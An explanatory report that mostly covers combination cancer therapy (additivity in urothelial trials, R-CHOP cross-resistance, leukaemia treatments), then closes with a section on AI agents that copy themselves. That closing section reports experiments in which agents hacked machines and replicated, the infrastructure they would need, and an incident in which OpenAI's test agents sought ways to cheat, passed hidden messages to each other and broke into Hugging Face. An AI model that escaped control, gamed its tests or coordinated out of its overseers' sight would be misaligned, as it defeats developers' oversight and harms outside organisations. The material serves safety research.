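A simple model of cell killing can explain additivity. Suppose a tumour of 10¹⁰ cells doubles every month and each drug quickly kills 99.9% of them. One drug leaves 10⁷ cells, which take about ten months to grow back. If the survivors of drug A are as sensitive to drug B as any other cells, both drugs leave 10⁴ cells, which take about 20 months. *A curative combination cancer therapy achieves high fractional cell killing* explains the success of R-CHOP, a lymphoma treatment, in a similar way.

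The multiplication argument assumed that only one cell in a million survives each drug. If so, most tumours of this size would never return, which would be far better than an additive gain. An additive gain of some months is consistent with the second drug killing many of the cells that survived the first, but it falls well short of a cure.

### Five trials in urothelial cancer

Schlachter, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Additivity, Not Synergy, Underlies the Efficacy of Current Combination Regimens*, analysed five phase III trials, the large randomised trials that usually decide whether a treatment becomes standard. All the patients had advanced urothelial cancer that had not yet been treated. The control groups received the usual chemotherapy, gemcitabine with a platinum drug (cisplatin or carboplatin).

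Each combination included an immunotherapy drug that blocks either PD-1, a protein that restrains immune cells, or PD-L1, the protein that binds to it. Pembrolizumab and nivolumab block PD-1, while atezolizumab and durvalumab block PD-L1.

The researchers built the expected result of each combination in four steps:

1. They reconstructed the progression-free survival of patients on each part of the combination from published curves. One part could itself be a pair, such as gemcitabine and cisplatin.
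2. They drew a time from each curve for every simulated patient, with a partial correlation between the two.
3. They added the two times and subtracted the time to the first scan, about two months.
4. They compared the resulting curve with the one from the trial.

The P value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the combination were exactly additive.

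| Trial | Combination | Patients in trial | P value | Compared with additivity | Longer survival than chemotherapy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EV-302 | Enfortumab vedotin and pembrolizumab | 886 | 0.144 | No significant difference | Yes |
| CheckMate 901 | Nivolumab, gemcitabine and cisplatin | 608 | 0.976 | No significant difference | Yes |
| DANUBE | Durvalumab and tremelimumab | 1,032 | 0.919 | No significant difference | No |
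| KEYNOTE-361 | Pembrolizumab, gemcitabine and either platinum drug | 1,010 | 0.025 | Worse | No |
| IMvigor130 | Atezolizumab, gemcitabine and either platinum drug | 1,213 | Below 0.000001 | Worse | No |

No combination did significantly better than additivity, but in EV-302, enfortumab vedotin (an antibody–drug conjugate) plus pembrolizumab cut the hazard of progression or death by 55% and the hazard of death by 53% compared with chemotherapy. The benefit was this large because both drugs work well alone. DANUBE added tremelimumab, which blocks another protein that restrains immune cells, to durvalumab. Tremelimumab does little alone in this cancer, and the small effect it added to durvalumab's was not enough to beat chemotherapy.

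If a combination only adds together the time each drug controls the cancer, giving the drugs one after the other might work about as well, provided that doctors could switch just before the cancer grew. In the calculation for the 22 patients, however, only giving both drugs at once could eradicate a tumour of a billion cells. In colorectal cancer without a KRAS mutation, Palmer and Sorger found that cetuximab lengthened median survival by roughly four to five months, whether patients took it alone after chemotherapy had failed or with their first chemotherapy.

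But many patients with urothelial cancer never get the second treatment. Schlachter and colleagues cite a large study in which only 43% of those who received a first treatment could go on to another, because the disease often makes people too ill. A combination helps by giving patients both drugs while they are still well enough to take them.

### Why carboplatin may have fallen short

KEYNOTE-361 and IMvigor130 let doctors choose between cisplatin and carboplatin, but CheckMate 901 allowed only cisplatin. Schlachter and colleagues therefore split the patients in the first two trials by platinum drug. The pooled results did not differ significantly from additivity in patients who received cisplatin (P = 0.35), but the cancer grew sooner than expected under additivity in those who received carboplatin (P < 0.001).

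Carboplatin's weaker effect on the cancer cannot explain this, because the expected curve already used results from patients on carboplatin. The researchers conclude that carboplatin reduces the benefit of immunotherapy, citing laboratory evidence that the two platinum drugs affect the immune system differently.

Patients' health may also explain part of the difference. Doctors usually choose carboplatin for people who cannot take cisplatin because of their kidneys or general health, and they may gain less from immunotherapy whichever chemotherapy they take. The conclusion for KEYNOTE-361 still held when the researchers used first-treatment data for pembrolizumab instead of data from patients who had already had chemotherapy. Only a trial that assigned the platinum drug at random could separate the effect of carboplatin from that of patients' health.

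### Other approved combinations

Palmer and Sorger re-analysed 15 trials of combinations, according to BioWorld. Independent action, in which each patient benefits only from whichever drug works better for them, was enough to explain the benefit of about two thirds of the combinations. One exception was the pairing of two chemotherapy drugs, fluorouracil and oxaliplatin, in pancreatic cancer. Median progression-free survival was under two months with either drug and 4.2 months with both. Almost no patients did well on either drug alone, so independent action could not account for the gain.

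The analysis included one pair of targeted drugs from the melanoma trials, dabrafenib and trametinib. The combination's median was 9.3 months, as independent action predicted, compared with 8.7 months for dabrafenib alone. This match does not show that trametinib failed to delay resistance. With longer follow-up, the combination's median rose to 11.0 months, while dabrafenib's stayed about the same. The simulation also assumed a correlation of about 0.28, whereas the mouse data suggested 0.72 for drugs against BRAF and MEK. With the higher figure, independent action would explain less of the gain.

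Hwangbo and colleagues also tested additivity in combinations that US regulators approved for advanced cancer between 1995 and 2020. They found suitable single-drug data for 37 of 84 combinations.

| Result of the combination | Number of combinations |
|---|---|
| Better than additivity | 2 (5%) |
| No significant difference from additivity | 25 (68%) |
| Worse than additivity, but consistent with independent action | 9 (24%) |
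| Worse than independent action | 1 (3%) |

Independent action could also explain 10 of the 25 combinations in the second row, for a total of 19 of 37. On average, the combinations improved progression-free survival by 13%. Independent action accounted for 7 percentage points of this, the added effect of the weaker drug for 4, and synergy for at most 2.

Even for the two combinations that seemed to beat additivity, the evidence is doubtful. One was palbociclib with letrozole for breast cancer, but the result was no longer significant after the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons. The other was daratumumab with two other drugs for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The data on daratumumab alone came from patients who had already had at least three treatments, while those in the combination trial had typically had one. Daratumumab may work better in patients who have had less treatment.

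Among 36 phase III trials published from 2014 to 2018, additivity also correctly predicted success for all 27 combinations that improved progression-free survival and failure for seven of the nine that did not. Palmer, Izar and colleagues (2022) had reached a similar conclusion about immunotherapy in *Predictable Clinical Benefits without Evidence of Synergy in Trials of Combination Therapies*. AACR's *Combination Therapies May Improve Outcomes* describes that analysis, which covered 13 trials in eight types of cancer.

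### What survival curves can hide

Different mechanisms can produce the same survival curve, because the curve records only how many patients are free of progression at each time. In one of Palmer and Sorger's simulations, two drugs acting independently, with unrelated responses, improved progression-free survival as much as tripling the dose of a single drug. The second drug gave each patient another chance to respond, while the higher dose gave the same patients a stronger treatment. Only the correlation between responses distinguishes the two cases, and researchers have to estimate it from cells and mice.

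The estimated correlation matters when independent action and additivity give similar predictions. Where Hwangbo and colleagues lacked data on a particular pair, varying the correlation within a plausible range changed the predicted progression-free survival by an average of 2 to 3 points in either direction. The two models' predictions differed by only 4 points on average.

A result that does not differ significantly from additivity is also weak evidence that the drugs are additive. Msaouel, Lee and Thall (2023), in *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials*, warn that a large P value almost never confirms the hypothesis under test. They suggest comparing P values to runs of coin tosses. The P value of 0.144 in EV-302 is about as surprising as three tails in a row, so the trial gives little reason to reject additivity but does not rule out some synergy. They also caution against assuming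 that the results of a single trial arm are typical of patients in general. Comparisons that take each drug's results from a different trial depend on that assumption.

Some of the biases would make the combinations look more synergistic than they were, which makes the lack of synergy more convincing. In 17 of the 37 approved combinations, the single-drug data came from patients who had already had more treatment than those given the combination. Drugs tend to work less well in such patients, so the expected result for the combination would be too low.

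How the combinations were selected is a bigger problem for questions about resistance. The analyses cover only drugs that patients could take together at close to their full single-drug doses, which excludes pairs like the PI3K and MEK inhibitors. Palmer and Sorger also could not analyse the 10–40% of patients who were still free of progression when most trials ended. If two drugs together eradicate some tumours that either drug alone would only have shrunk, the patients with those tumours are in this group, and the benefit might not appear for years.

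## Blood cancers that combinations cure

Combination therapy cures several cancers of the blood and lymph system, so the multiplication argument can hold for cancer cells. R-CHOP, a five-drug treatment, cures roughly 60% of patients with diffuse large B-cell lymphoma, and two drugs cure most patients with acute promyelocytic leukaemia. In chronic myeloid leukaemia, a single targeted drug often controls the disease for many years.

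### Five drugs against lymphoma

Diffuse large B-cell lymphoma is a fast-growing cancer of B cells, the white blood cells that make antibodies. It usually forms masses in the lymph nodes. A newly diagnosed patient often has more than 10¹⁰ cancer cells, about as many as some of the 22 patients with metastases had.

| Drug in R-CHOP | How it acts |
|---|---|
| Rituximab | Binds to CD20, a protein on the surface of B cells, and exposes them to immune attack |
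| Cyclophosphamide | Ties the two strands of DNA together |
| Doxorubicin | Blocks an enzyme that untangles DNA |
| Vincristine | Disrupts the fibres that pull chromosomes apart during division |
| Prednisone | A steroid that kills lymphoma cells or slows their growth |

R-CHOP is mostly chemotherapy. Only rituximab acts on a particular surface protein, CD20, which the cancer cells can lose and still survive. The success of R-CHOP is therefore evidence for combining drugs in general, but only indirect evidence for combining targeted drugs.

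Doctors found the five-drug combination by trying combinations in patients. Cyclophosphamide, vincristine and prednisone cured some people, adding doxorubicin cured more, and adding rituximab cured still more. Independent action cannot explain these cures, because a single drug almost never cures the disease.

### How often resistance to the five drugs overlaps

Combinations might cure these cancers because the drugs strengthen each other, or because a cell that resists one drug rarely resists the others. Adam Palmer, Christopher Chidley and Peter Sorger tested both explanations in *A curative combination cancer therapy achieves high fractional cell killing* (2019).

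None of the 26 possible combinations of two to five drugs showed significant synergy in tests on three lymphoma cell lines. All five drugs together were roughly additive in two of the lines. In the third, killing half the cells took 1.7 times the dose that additivity predicts. Some of the drugs interfere with each other. Vincristine kills cells as they divide, but cyclophosphamide and doxorubicin damage DNA, which can stop a cell from dividing.

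To measure cross-resistance, the researchers treated lymphoma cells with a chemical that causes mutations and put DNA barcodes into a million of them. After the cells had multiplied, they gave each culture only one drug, with three cultures per drug. Giving all the drugs at once would have made it impossible to distinguish a family of cells that strongly resisted one drug from one that weakly resisted several. They counted a family as resistant if its barcode became at least ten times more common. The table leaves out prednisone, which only slowed the cells' growth.

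| Resistant to | Families, out of about a million |
|---|---|
| A given drug | 2,000 to 13,000 |
| A given pair of drugs | 30 to 300 |
| A given set of three | 1 to 10 |
| All four | 0 |

The researchers measured the overlap on a scale from 0, where resistance to multiple drugs is only as common as chance predicts, to 1, where it is as common as possible. With two drugs, a score of 1 means that every cell that resists the drug with fewer resistant cells also resists the other. The average was 0.016, which they describe as close to the theoretical minimum.

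If 10,000 families resist drug A and 5,000 resist drug B, 50 would resist both by chance alone, and 5,000 would if the overlap were complete. A value of 0.016 gives about 130, more than twice the chance figure but far below the maximum.

The same value would matter more in a tumour where resistance to each drug is rare. If one cell in a million resists each drug and 1.6% of those cells also resist the other, a tumour of 10¹⁰ cells contains about 160 doubly resistant cells. If resistance to the two drugs were independent, the expected number would be 0.01. A small overlap in resistance to two drugs can therefore prevent a cure, as the cross-resistance term did in the calculation for the 22 patients. R-CHOP includes three more drugs that could kill such cells. The experiment found no family that resisted all four drugs it tested, but with a million families it could not detect resistance much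 rarer than one in a million.

To find which genes cause resistance, which barcodes do not show, the researchers also changed the activity of about 19,000 genes, one gene per cell. When turned down, 19 genes made lymphoma cells resistant to two of the four drugs, and four genes made them resistant to three. No gene gave resistance to all four.

Increasing the activity of genes gave a less reassuring result. The researchers had to use chronic myeloid leukaemia cells, which are easier to modify, and they tested only the three chemotherapy drugs. Forty-two genes protected cells against two of the drugs, and four protected them against all three. Two of those four help a cell make glutathione, a molecule that neutralises toxic substances. Patients whose lymphomas have very active glutathione genes also tend to die sooner on the four-drug version of the treatment. So a single change can weaken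 all the chemotherapy in R-CHOP, but this screen did not include rituximab, which kills cells in a different way. Pumps that expel drugs protected cells against doxorubicin and vincristine but not cyclophosphamide.

### How the fractions multiply

If one drug kills 99% of cancer cells and a second kills 99% of those that remain, 1% of 1% survive, or one cell in 10⁴. The table continues the calculation for a lymphoma of 10¹⁰ cells, assuming no cross-resistance.

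| Drugs, each killing 99% | Share of cells that survive | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 10² | 100 million |
| Two | 1 in 10⁴ | 1 million |
| Three | 1 in 10⁶ | 10,000 |
| Four | 1 in 10⁸ | 100 |
| Five | 1 in 10¹⁰ | 1 |

The researchers infer from the size of the tumours that each drug in R-CHOP must kill an average of 99% to 99.9% of the cancer cells to cure a patient. Nobody has measured this in patients. It is also unknown whether treatment has to kill every cancer cell or whether the immune system can clear a small number that survive.

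The calculation can also explain why R-CHOP fails in many patients. If one of the five drugs does nothing against a particular lymphoma, about 100 cells survive instead of one, even without cross-resistance. Patients with larger tumours also need a higher total kill.

Some of the combinations in urothelial cancer were also additive, but they usually delayed the cancer without curing it, probably because each drug had a smaller effect. Five drugs that each have a large effect can together eradicate the disease, but adding two small effects gives a few more months.

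However, adding more drugs does not always help. Before rituximab was available, a seven-drug treatment called ProMACE-CytaBOM did no better than the four drugs that were later combined with rituximab to make R-CHOP. Some of the seven drugs may have been ineffective in many patients, or cancer cells may have resisted some of them through the same mechanisms. Overlapping side effects may also have forced doctors to lower the doses. The drugs in R-CHOP mostly have different dose-limiting side effects, so patients can take them together at close to full doses.

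These experiments used cultured cells, which differ from lymphomas in patients. Prednisone alone can shrink lymphomas in people, but its active form killed none of the seven cell lines tested, perhaps because the lines came from patients whose cancers had already survived steroids. The cultures also reproduced only one of the main ways rituximab kills cells.

### Two drugs against one fusion protein

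In acute promyelocytic leukaemia, two chromosomes have exchanged pieces, joining parts of two genes, *PML* and *RARA*. The resulting fusion protein stops white blood cells from maturing, so the immature cells accumulate. Retinoic acid, a relative of vitamin A, binds to the RARA part of the protein and makes the cells mature, after which they stop dividing. Arsenic trioxide binds to the PML part and makes the cell break the protein down.

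*Reawakening Differentiation Therapy in Acute Myeloid Leukemia*, a review, describes 212 patients without high-risk disease who took both drugs. After five years, 96.3% were alive and 5.5% had relapsed. Children have done equally well. *A multicenter single-arm clinical study of Chinese children's cancer group-acute promyelocytic leukemia-2017* reports on 200 patients who took retinoic acid with a traditional medicine containing arsenic as part of their treatment after the first remission. Six-year survival was 100% in the low-risk group and 97.6% in the high-risk group.

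Neither study had a control group, but the results are good enough not to need one. According to *Normal life expectancy after all-trans retinoic acid and arsenic trioxide*, a letter to a medical journal, this leukaemia was once among the most lethal acute leukaemias and is now the most curable form of acute myeloid leukaemia. Some patients still die early in treatment, before the drugs can work. Patients with more than 10,000 white blood cells per microlitre usually need a third drug, such as the chemotherapy drug idarubicin, according to *Acute and Chronic Leukemia in Sub‐Saharan Africa*.

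In melanoma, BRAF and MEK inhibitors both weaken the same growth signal, and a cell can escape both by strengthening that signal. Retinoic acid and arsenic also share a target, but they bind to different parts of it and disable it in different ways. A mutation in the RARA part of the target can keep retinoic acid from working while leaving the arsenic site intact.

Results from patients support this explanation. *Risk factors associated with early death, disease relapse and second primary malignancies* reports that arsenic produced complete remission in 50–70% of patients whose leukaemia had returned or not responded to earlier treatment. By comparison, adding a MEK inhibitor after a BRAF inhibitor had failed shrank only 15% of melanomas. The comparison is rough because the leukaemia patients had received various treatments and arsenic is a strong drug on its own.

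Binding to separate sites on a protein is not enough to cure a cancer. Trastuzumab and pertuzumab also bind to different parts of one protein, yet metastatic breast cancer eventually progresses in nearly all patients who take them. The leukaemia cells probably depend more on their fusion protein than breast cancer cells do on the protein these two drugs target. Breast cancer cells can replace a lost growth signal with another, but leukaemia cells start to mature when they lose the fusion protein, and a different growth signal may not prevent that.

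### When one targeted drug is enough

The cells in chronic myeloid leukaemia contain the Philadelphia chromosome, which forms when two chromosomes exchange pieces. It produces the fusion protein BCR::ABL1, a kinase that is always active. Kinases are enzymes that switch on other proteins by attaching phosphate groups to them. Imatinib blocks this kinase, and many patients stay in remission on it for years. Some can eventually stop taking it, but others relapse when they do, so long-term control is not always a cure.

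Current research still compares single drugs. The ASC4FIRST trial tested asciminib against the older kinase inhibitors in newly diagnosed patients. OncLive's *Asciminib Maintains Superior MMR and Favorable Safety at 3 Years* (2026) reports that more patients on asciminib had reached a major molecular response after three years, meaning that BCR::ABL1 in their blood had fallen to a thousandth of a standard starting level. Patients on asciminib also tolerated their treatment better.

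As Bozic and colleagues suggested, a single drug may work here because few of the leukaemia cells can regrow the disease. The table applies their formula for lasting resistant lineages to a cancer of 10¹⁰ cells and a drug that any one of 50 mutations can defeat. It counts only the cells that can regrow the cancer.

| Share of cells that can regrow the cancer | Number of such cells | Expected lasting resistant lineages | Chance of none before treatment |
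|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10¹⁰ | 500 | Practically 0% |
| 1 in 20 | 5 × 10⁸ | 25 | Practically 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁷ | 0.5 | 61% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10⁵ | 0.005 | 99.5% |

The second row corresponds to a solid tumour with an unusually small share of stem cells. If the share in chronic myeloid leukaemia is closer to those in the last two rows, a patient has a good chance of starting treatment without any resistant stem cells. But the argument is partly circular, because the success of imatinib is one of the reasons for thinking that the pool of stem cells is small. A small pool also does not guarantee a cure, because stem cells that survive the drug can restart the leukaemia when the patient stops treatment.

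### A kinase inhibitor and an antibody

Philadelphia-positive acute lymphoblastic leukaemia has the same BCR::ABL1 protein as chronic myeloid leukaemia but is much harder to control. Only about 20% of patients survived five years before kinase inhibitors were available, according to *Upfront Immunotherapy Approaches in the Management of Adults with Acute Lymphoblastic Leukemia*. Resistance to the earlier inhibitors is common. A single driver that a drug can block therefore doesn't fully explain imatinib's success in the chronic disease. The acute leukaemia may have more cells that can regrow it, or other mutations that help it survive.

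Resistance often comes from T315I, a mutation in BCR::ABL1 that makes imatinib and several later drugs ineffective. Ponatinib blocks BCR::ABL1 with this or any other single mutation, according to *Ponatinib vs Imatinib in Frontline Philadelphia Chromosome-Positive Acute Lymphoblastic Leukemia* (2024). On its own, it is still not enough for most patients. In a trial of ponatinib and steroids in older or frail patients, sensitive tests found no remaining leukaemia in 40% of cases, according to *how i treat* (2025), an article on treating the disease.

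Doctors now combine kinase inhibitors with blinatumomab, an antibody that binds to CD19 on B cells with one end and to T cells, a type of immune cell, with the other. The T cell then kills the B cell. A mutation in BCR::ABL1 does not protect a cell from this attack. A cell that stops making CD19 can escape blinatumomab but remains sensitive to the kinase inhibitor.

In the D-ALBA trial, 63 patients received the kinase inhibitor dasatinib and then the antibody blinatumomab. *Toward a chemotherapy and allo-HSCT free future* reports that 29% had a molecular response (little or no leukaemia on sensitive tests) after dasatinib, 60% after two cycles of blinatumomab and 81% after further cycles. Blinatumomab seems to have killed many cells that survived dasatinib, although longer treatment with dasatinib may explain some of the improvement.

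The randomised ALL2820 trial, published in 2026, compared ponatinib followed by blinatumomab with imatinib plus chemotherapy. The figures come from Adnkronos' *Tumori, leucemia linfoblastica acuta Ph+ dell’adulto*, an Italian news report.

| | Ponatinib and blinatumomab | Imatinib and chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 158 | 78 |
| Complete remission after the first phase | 94% | 79% |
| Molecular response after the second phase | 71% | 49% |
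| Event-free after two years | 86% | 67% |
| Relapsed within two years | 5% | 13% |
| Alive after two years | 90% | 85% |

An "event" was death, relapse or failure of the treatment to clear the leukaemia. The difference in survival is small, perhaps because patients in the control group could switch to ponatinib and blinatumomab if their leukaemia persisted or reappeared, as *Phase 3 data demonstrate superiority of ponatinib, blinatumomab over imatinib, chemotherapy* (Daly, 2026) notes. The trial changed both parts of the treatment at once, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from blinatumomab and how much from a better kinase inhibitor.

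A targeted drug can fail against cells that lack its target. By late 2025, one patient in each arm had relapsed with leukaemia cells that lacked BCR::ABL1, probably from a subclone present before treatment. Cells can also survive where too little of a drug reaches them. In *Molecular characterization and predictors of relapse in patients with Ph + ALL*, researchers testing ponatinib and blinatumomab also injected chemotherapy into the fluid around the spinal cord. They raised the number of injections from 12 to 15 because they feared more relapses in the brain and spinal cord.

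It is too early to call most of these patients cured. The median follow-up in ALL2820 was just under two years, and ecancer reports that a separate study is testing whether patients with no detectable leukaemia can safely stop the kinase inhibitor.

### What these cancers share

The evidence for each possible reason behind these successes varies in strength.

| Feature | Where it applies | Evidence |
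|---|---|---|
| A single driver | The three leukaemias | Tests find the fusion gene in patients' cells, but its role in the success of treatment is inferred |
| Few cells able to regrow the cancer | Possibly chronic myeloid leukaemia | Inferred |
| Drugs with different escape routes | The lymphoma, acute promyelocytic leukaemia and Philadelphia-positive acute leukaemia | Measured in cell cultures for R-CHOP, otherwise inferred mainly from how the drugs work |
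| Tolerable doses | All four | Observed in patients |

A cancer doesn't need to have a single driver to be curable. Diffuse large B-cell lymphomas have many different mutations, and R-CHOP can cure them without blocking any particular driver. Its drugs only need to kill a large share of the cells in sufficiently different ways.

Bozic and colleagues warned that success in leukaemia does not show that targeted combinations will work in solid tumours, which differ in structure and in how they evolve. The lymphoma also forms large masses, which partly answers this objection. But B-cell cancers have another advantage over most solid tumours, because patients can live for months without the healthy cells of the same type. Rituximab and blinatumomab destroy healthy B cells along with the cancer, since both carry the drugs' targets, CD20 and CD19. An antibody that destroyed every cell of the lung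 or bowel lining along with the cancer would kill the patient.

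## AI agents that copy themselves: what has been shown

Some AI models can copy themselves to another computer and start the copy running, and the copy can then do the same. Researchers have demonstrated this only on test networks that they had made easy to attack.

A language model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers it acquires in training. An agent is a program that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. A working copy of an agent built on a language model needs the weights, software that runs them, and software that turns the model's output into commands. A rogue AI population would consist of copies that run and multiply without the permission of the people responsible for them.

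### Palisade's experiment

In May 2026, Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, published the first full demonstration of an AI agent copying itself. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 1,000 runs. In a typical run, an agent started on one machine in a closed network, with instructions to break into a second machine and install a working copy of itself there. The agent had no human help, and the run counted as a success if the copy answered requests.

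The Qwen models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and they copied their own weights. The weights of Claude and GPT stay on their companies' servers, so those models installed Qwen3.5-122B instead of themselves. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of weights.

| Model | Runs | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success rate, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
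| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 47 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 31 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 48 | 16 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 127 | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 36 | 12 | 33% |

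Counting refusals as failures would lower the rate for Qwen3.5-122B from 19% to 7%. But refusals are a weak barrier in open-weight models, because anyone can remove them with further training. The rate for Opus rose from 6% to 81% in nine months, so newer models would probably do better.

The copies could also copy themselves. The researchers saved successful copies of Qwen3.5-122B and started new runs from them, each against a different machine. The success rate was 19% for the first step, 9% for the second and 6% for the third. The copies gained full control of the next machine in 94% of runs at the second step and 96% at the third, compared with 64% for the original, so the decline does not show that copying damaged the model. Most failures at those two steps came later, during installation.

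In a separate demonstration, after a single instruction, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a rented machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then ended the experiment.

Palisade also built a simulator that applies the measured speeds and success rates to an unlimited supply of machines. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that Opus produced 13,000 simulated copies in twelve hours, the number doubling about every 53 minutes. The researchers call this an upper limit. Each test machine had one simple weakness and none of the usual defences, and the agents knew which machine to attack. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, expected much less alarming results on a company network with even moderate monitoring.

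### Earlier tests of the separate steps

Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Pan and colleagues in which an older model, Qwen2.5-32B, copied itself in 70% of trials. That model already had access to the second machine and did not need to break in, so the result does not mean it is better at spreading than the newer models.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the parts of the self-copying process separately. In 2025, *RepliBench*, by Black, Stickland and colleagues, tested five models on 201 tasks that covered obtaining money and computing power, taking model weights out of a protected system, installing copies and keeping them in place. Given ten attempts at each, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded at least half the time on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, according to Air and colleagues.

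UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) explains that RepliBench tests the steps of self-replication separately, not as a whole sequence. Where possible, RepliBench simulates outside services, such as payment processors and cloud providers. A model that fails an essential step probably cannot replicate, but one that passes each step separately may still fail to combine them.

Air and colleagues report that AISI's measure of replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but AISI saw no model try to replicate unprompted in its tests. They also cite a study in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when researchers put them under pressure in a simulated job and gave them access to a group of servers.

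### Spreading to cheap devices

Most computers cannot run the models in Palisade's experiment. In October 2026, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested whether household devices could host a replicating model. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports that models with up to 30 billion weights could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

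Anthropic ran one such model, Gemma4-26B, across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. Together they produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or roughly a thousand words an hour.

In a second test, a much larger model, GLM-5.2, spread software through a network of eight simulated Android devices. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* points out that GLM-5.2 did not copy itself. With 744 billion weights, it was too large for the devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device it reached. Switching off that server would have stopped the spread.

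The models that could manage the whole process were too large for the devices, and the smaller ones were unreliable. The devices also had no login protection, which is why Anthropic calls the result an upper bound. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

Zhou and Freeman predicted that small models would match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. The forecast extrapolates from the models' general ability, not their success at copying themselves, according to Kopalnia Wiedzy's *Anthropic sprawdzał, czy AI może zainfekować sprzęty domowe*. Outside experts disagreed about how much the study proves. In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's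 National Cyber Security Centre, called the paper interesting but said it had "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was more worried, because a program that improvises and doesn't depend on a central service could be hard to contain.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This is the most serious known case of AI agents escaping their developers' controls, but the agents did not copy themselves. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what they did. Two of the three investigators work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, which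 could remove confidential information from their report.

On 8 July, OpenAI started testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents. Each was supposed to work in isolation. Some had been given impossible tasks by mistake. While looking for ways to cheat, agents discovered they could leave messages for each other in a shared software library. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there by 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

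Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others. This let the group do things that a single agent of similar ability was unlikely to manage.

This was coordination among agents that were already running, not a case of agents copying themselves in the wild. The group grew because more agents found the messages and because OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July. By the morning of 12 July, many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators the investigators identified, and activity against Hugging Face had fallen sharply.

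OpenAI's own report, also from August, shows how long such activity can continue without an effective response. Agents first used the software library to exchange messages in May. OpenAI took the library offline on 5 July, after agents gained administrator access, and resumed the tests on 7 July with new restrictions. The next day, agents found another way to leave messages. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and a day later linked it to the break-in at Hugging Face, which had ended a week before.

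### AI agents in criminal attacks

Later in 2026, criminals used AI agents in real attacks, but in the published accounts, people ran the agents for their own purposes. In September, *Carbonato Botnet Compromises Docker Hosts to Deploy Telegram-Controlled Hermes AI Agent* (The Hacker News, 2026) described a botnet, a network of hacked computers, that installs an AI agent on its victims' machines for a human operator to direct. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a malicious agent that takes over other AI systems to mine cryptocurrency. This agent recruits models that are already running, which is different from copying itself.

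In November, Google reported the first attacks it had seen in which AI found and exploited weaknesses without human intervention. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that an operator had set up the server behind the attacks and connected it to several AI models. Some people suspected AI when computer systems failed at several large American organisations that month. Investigations pointed to ordinary technical faults, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, and officials reported no evidence of malicious AI.

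### What a copy needs

A copy of an AI model needs a computer with enough memory and usually one or more GPUs, the processors that run most large models. The table uses the hardware and rental prices that Air and colleagues give. The last column is for copies that run all the time.

| Model | Hardware for one copy | Rent per hour | Rent for 1,000 copies for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B or Qwen3.6-35B | One A100 GPU | $1–2 | $9–18 million |
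| Qwen3.5-122B | Two H100 GPUs | $5–8 | $44–70 million |

A copy of one of the smaller models would therefore have to earn or steal $24–48 a day to rent the hardware it runs on. It could avoid the rent by running on hacked machines, but few servers on the internet have suitable GPUs. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that are both suitable and vulnerable.

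Stolen accounts with AI companies are another source of computing power. Help Net Security reports that thieves have run up charges of as much as $1 million before anyone stopped them. But the AI company still holds the weights and can cut off access. One botnet made millions of requests in about a day before the stolen credentials stopped working. A model such as Claude or GPT would first have to get its own weights out to become independent of the company. An open-weight model can download another copy of itself, as some of Palisade's agents did.

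Large models are also slow to copy. The files for Qwen3.5-122B total about 119 gigabytes and would take at least two and a half hours to send at 100 megabits a second. O'Reilly argues that sending this much data to every newly hacked machine would attract attention. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine at companies that work with AI. In their tests, making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies typically take ten days to detect an intruder.

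Household devices far outnumber GPU servers. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) mentions Kimwolf, an ordinary botnet that infected more than two million devices, mostly Android TV boxes. At 15 boxes per copy, that many devices could run about 130,000 copies of Gemma4-26B. The copies would probably run even more slowly than in Anthropic's test, because boxes in different homes would have to exchange data over the internet.

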